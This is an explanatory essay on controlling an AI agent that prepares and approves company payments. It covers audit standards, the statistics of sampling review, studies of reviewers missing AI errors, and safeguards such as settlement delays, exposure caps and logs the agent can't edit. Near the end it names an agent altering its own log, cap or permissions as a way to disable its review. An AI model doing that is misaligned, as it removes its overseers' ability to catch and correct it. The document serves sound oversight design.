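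The PCAOB acknowledges that collusion and improper management override can defeat any system of internal control. Fixed rules are vulnerable too, because most companies need some way to bypass them when the software wrongly blocks an urgent payment. A finance director who can suspend the rules alone can pay anyone. It is safer if each suspension requires a second person's consent, applies to one named payment and expires the same day.

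## Compensating controls when roles cannot be separated

Some organisations have no second person to give consent. In a charity with one bookkeeper, the same person may enter a bill, approve it and send the money, and the treasurer reads the bank statement at the end of the month. Reading the statement is a compensating control, a safeguard that reduces the same risk when the normal control cannot operate. A company that lets one agent prepare and approve its payments also needs a compensating control, but a monthly review of the statement won't reduce the risk much if the agent makes 2,000 payments a day.

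### How good the substitute has to be

Under the PCAOB's auditing standard, a compensating control counts in a company's favour only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A misstatement is a wrong figure in the accounts, and it is material if it is large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Suppose the threshold for one company is $500,000. Even a careful monthly comparison of spending with the budget would not qualify if the director doing it asked questions only about differences of more than $2 million.

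The severity of a weakness depends on what could happen, so the company can't defend the arrangement by pointing out that its agent has never made a bad payment. The auditor also considers how much money and how many transactions are exposed. With 2,000 payments a day averaging $5,000 each, the daily exposure is $10 million.

The PCAOB's test concerns the accounts, however, so a company can pass it and still lose money to theft. If a thief takes $600,000 through the agent and an accountant discovers the theft before year-end, the company can record the loss and publish correct accounts. It therefore needs a second threshold for how much it is prepared to lose before anyone notices.

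GAO tells federal managers to design alternative controls where segregation of duties is not practical "because of limited personnel or other factors". A company that bought the agent to save on staff might cite that saving as one of the other factors, but it could probably still find a person to approve the largest payments and would then need alternative controls only for the rest. GAO also wants managers to consider preventive controls first. In the rare cases where prevention would work better but isn't possible, they should strengthen and speed up the controls that detect problems afterwards, because those controls are only as effective as the correction that follows.

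### Why a small business can manage

The PCAOB accepts that a small company may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties, and asks the auditor to judge whether the company's alternative controls work. Small businesses have long relied on three such controls: the owner looks through the payments, an outside accountant reconciles the books with the bank statement, and the bank sends statements or confirms balances directly to someone other than the bookkeeper.

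An owner who sees 40 payments a month knows most of the suppliers and is protecting their own money. The accountant can't move the company's money, and the bookkeeper can't alter a bank statement they never handle. Crundwell made sure that Dixon's statements came to her, and her scheme ended when a colleague got them from the bank.

The accountant and the bank can do the same for a company whose agent holds both roles. The owner's review is harder to preserve, because nobody would recognise all the suppliers when there are 2,000 payments a day instead of 40 a month. The usual answer is to have a person review a sample.

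### Reviewing 5 per cent of 2,000 payments

Suppose a person reviews 100 of the day's 2,000 payments, chosen at random by software that the agent can't influence. Each bad payment has a 95 per cent chance of staying out of the sample. If there are n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one is approximately:

1 − 0.95ⁿ

The chance is 5 per cent for a single bad payment and 40 per cent for ten. It reaches 90 per cent at about 45 bad payments.

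A sample with no bad payments is also weak evidence that the other 1,900 are correct. If 3 per cent of all payments were bad, about 60 a day, a sample of 100 would still miss all of them nearly 5 per cent of the time. After 20 days the reviewer has checked 2,000 payments, and if all were correct, the company can be fairly confident that the agent makes no more than about three bad payments a day. Random sampling can therefore reveal a regular mistake, which is the purpose of the monthly samples that Emett recommends.

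These figures assume that the reviewer notices every bad payment in the sample.

### How often reviewers notice

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task fairly close to checking an invoice. The researchers showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in the digits and 77 per cent of figures from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31 per cent of errors that people could spot only by understanding the rules in the instructions, such as which emissions count.

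The misplaced decimal point in version A of the payment resembles an error in the digits. Version B is more like the last kind of error, or worse, because the false account number may match the supplier's file, so the payment may look correct on the screen.

Participants spent about 55 seconds on a table whether the AI's figure was right or wrong. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. When participants had to type in the correct figure after rejecting the AI's, they accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so overall accuracy barely changed. A payment screen that requires a written reason for a hold but only a click for an approval could have the same effect. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. All the participants were crowdworkers, and accountants might do better on the rules.

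Skilled work is also hard to oversee. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with some knowledge of Python oversaw a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and the researchers had warned participants that a program could pass the checks and still be wrong. Participants resolved 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed, although some of the extra time must have gone on repairs.

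In the same experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a program with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. Eleven cases are too few to be sure the effect is real. If it is, it is discouraging for payment review, because a reviewer may see hundreds of correct payments between two bad ones.

Reviewers also stop correct work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's assessments of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of planted errors and disputed 10 per cent of the correct assessments. Suppose a payment reviewer performed the same way and 10 of each day's 2,000 payments were bad. The sample would contain one bad payment every two days on average. The reviewer would catch one about every four or five days and question about ten correct payments a day. The reviewer could easily conclude that questioning payments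 is a waste of time.

### Deferring to the machine, and ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. Expertise doesn't remove it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an older experiment with 27 radiologists, in which very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5 per cent when an AI had suggested a wrong rating. More recently, Monash University's *AI blind spot* described an experiment with over 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it.

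It may help if reviewers make their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing a recommendation. Members of the public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of cases, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. The task was too different from reading mammograms to compare the results directly, but the result is a reason to withhold the agent's figure from a human reviewer until they have read the invoice, as with an approving agent.

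Auditors sometimes err in the opposite direction. In two experiments published in *Contemporary Accounting Research*, auditors discounted good advice from specialists because it drew on AI (Gies Business, 2026). The researchers, writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), attribute some of this resistance to experienced auditors' discomfort with the idea that digital expertise may outrank their own. A study of 173 auditors found that they were less likely to follow up warning signs from analytical tools they had inherited than from tools they had developed (AlphaGalileo, *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*).

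A reviewer could make both mistakes on the same payment by trusting the agent that prepared it and dismissing another system's warning about it. None of these experiments measured how often auditors catch a payment agent's errors. A company can measure this for its own reviewers by adding flawed test payments to the sample, set up so that no money can leave the company.

### What a missed payment costs

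If the reviewer notices a share d of the bad payments they see, the chance of catching at least one of n bad payments becomes:

1 − (1 − 0.05d)ⁿ

| Share noticed | Chance of catching at least one of ten | Bad payments needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 45 |
| 82% (digit errors) | 34% | 55 |
| 39% (hidden program defects) | 18% | 117 |
| 31% (rule errors) | 14% | 147 |

Suppose a thief uses the agent to send ten payments of $48,000 in one day, and the reviewer checks the sample the next morning. The company has already lost $480,000 by then. If the reviewer has a 39 per cent chance of noticing each fraudulent payment in the sample, there is an 82 per cent chance that the reviewer will miss all ten and the thief can continue.

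A patient thief might send one bad payment a day. On average, the thief would send 1 / (0.05 × 0.39), or about 51, bad payments up to and including the first one caught, for a total of $2.5 million. Even with a perfect reviewer, the average would be 20 payments, or $960,000.

An impatient thief could take everything within the agent's reach in a single day. If the bank account holds $3 million, 62 payments of $48,000 would nearly empty it. A perfect reviewer would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of them in the next morning's sample, but only after the money had left the account.

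A 5 per cent sample would also do little to deter a single theft. The employee tempted by $48,000 in the earlier example would give up only if a new safeguard had at least about a 10 per cent chance of exposing them. The sample has a 5 per cent chance if the reviewer is perfect, and a 2 per cent chance if the reviewer notices only 39 per cent of the thefts they review. The less observant reviewer would have to check about 27 per cent of payments to deter this employee.

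Human review takes a lot of time. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food benefits, assumes that a person needs five minutes to check each case an AI has flagged. At that rate, reviewing 100 payments would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, and reviewing 27 per cent of 2,000 payments would take 45 hours. The agent's accuracy doesn't determine how much review is enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

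A mixture of targeted and random checks is a better use of the reviewer's day. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 payments go to new or recently changed bank accounts. The reviewer examines all 40, and 60 of the others at random. This raises the chance that a person examines a payment like version B from 5 per cent to 100 per cent. The chance for a payment like version A falls to about 3 per cent, which may be acceptable because an honest supplier can return an overpayment.

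### Five other safeguards

Sampling is one of six safeguards that a company could put around an agent with both roles. They do quite different things:

| Safeguard | Catches errors | Deters fraud | Fixes accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of a sample | Frequent ones | Weakly, unless it targets risky payments | For the reviewed payments only |
| Independent reconciliation | Yes, often weeks later | Yes, if the thief can't alter the records | Partly, through whoever signs it |
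| Delayed settlement | No, but gives others time to | Only with a review during the delay | No |
| Reversible transactions | No, but can undo them | Only if reversal beats the thief | No |
| Cap on total exposure | No, but limits the damage | Somewhat, by limiting the gain | No |
| Log the agent can't edit | Not by itself | Only if someone reads it | Identifies who acted |

**Reconciliation** catches different problems depending on which records a person compares. Comparing the company's books with the bank statement would catch neither version of the $48,000 payment, because the agent recorded exactly what it paid. The supplier's statement of account would expose both, showing a $43,200 overpayment in version A and an unpaid $48,000 invoice in version B. The person reconciling must get this statement directly from the supplier, and should also get the list of payments directly from the bank.

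Checking individual items is also important, because a $48,000 theft is only 0.02 per cent of the $210 million that the agent pays in a month of 21 working days. GAO regards a control as more precise when it works at a more detailed level. Software can do much of this detailed work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short drafts of financial figures for three companies, and some drafts contained one wrong figure. It caught about a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the companies' published statements, and all of them when it could look up nine. This suggests that an agent under separate control could check every supplier's statement and pass the mismatches to a person, though it isn't evidence about how well people would do the checking.

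**A delay** between approval and settlement allows payments to be reviewed before the money leaves. If the bank holds the ten stolen payments for two days, and catching one of them leads the company to stop the other nine, the reviewer who notices 39 per cent has an 18 per cent chance of saving all $480,000. With no delay, the same discovery saves only later payments. The bank or other software outside the agent's control has to enforce the delay, and the company has to avoid exempting "urgent" payments, since a thief will mark theirs urgent. Holding only payments to new accounts would inconvenience far fewer suppliers.

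**Reversibility** varies with the method of payment. The company can often dispute a card payment, but a bank transfer may be final within seconds, leaving the company dependent on the recipient's goodwill. In version A, the recipient is a real supplier who wants more orders, so the company will probably get its money back or deduct it from the next bill. In version B, the thief may empty the account within hours, and a right to reverse the payment then helps little unless a bank must cover the loss.

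**An exposure cap** has to limit the total amount the agent can pay. With only a $10,000 limit on each payment, the agent could still send $20 million in 2,000 payments. A daily cap is better but not sufficient, because the greatest possible loss is the daily cap times the number of days before someone stops the agent. If the cap on payments to new accounts is $100,000 a day and the first reliable warning is a supplier's statement 21 working days later, the company could lose $2.1 million.

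The company could instead cap the total value of payments that suppliers have not yet confirmed receiving. With a cap of $200,000, the agent can keep paying new accounts as confirmations arrive, but it has to stop when unconfirmed payments reach the limit. A thief could then take at most $200,000 this way, however long payments go unreviewed. The confirmation must come through contact details already on file. All agents that can pay from the same funds have to share one cap, since giving ten agents separate caps would multiply the possible loss by ten.

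A log that the agent can't edit helps the company trace an approval, but it doesn't show whether an account number is false. GAO suggests that managers periodically inspect access logs. The inspector should also compare the log with the bank's list of payments. If the bank made 2,000 payments and the log has 1,999, one payment went out by a route the log doesn't cover.

No safeguard in the table supplies a person who answers for every approval, so the agent still needs a named owner.

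### When a later review is too late

A critic could object that reviewing payments afterwards only documents losses. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that internal auditors often find AI errors after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people have to supervise while the agents are working.

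The critic is right about a single payment that nobody can recover, but most of the agent's errors will recur and involve money the company can recover. If the agent misreads one supplier's number format, finding the first overpayment lets the company prevent the next fifty and ask for its money back. A later review can also deter an employee, though it does much less to deter a foreign attacker.

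Requiring approval before every action is also an incomplete control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people get used to confirmation prompts and start approving them without scrutiny. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026), a proposal for how accountants should work with AI, also warns that mandatory verification can become a formality. A company should therefore require prior approval only for the actions that need it.

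These are the actions whose harm is both irreversible and greater than the company, or whoever else would suffer it, could accept. An irrecoverable payment of $20 doesn't qualify, and a sample is good enough for it. For the following, a later review is never adequate:

- Sending a sum the company could not survive losing by a method that nobody can reverse.
- Publishing confidential records, such as employees' medical details, because people who have read them can't forget them.
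- Deleting the only copy of a record, including its backups.
- Releasing a dose of medicine or switching off safety equipment, where a mistake could injure or kill someone.
- Changing the log, the exposure cap or the agent's own permissions, because the change could disable the review that was supposed to find it.

An agent that contacts a person only after taking such a step gives that person "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it. The company can have someone else approve these actions first, or withhold the permission from the agent. Withholding it is usually better for the last item on the list, since an agent that pays suppliers does not need to edit its own log.
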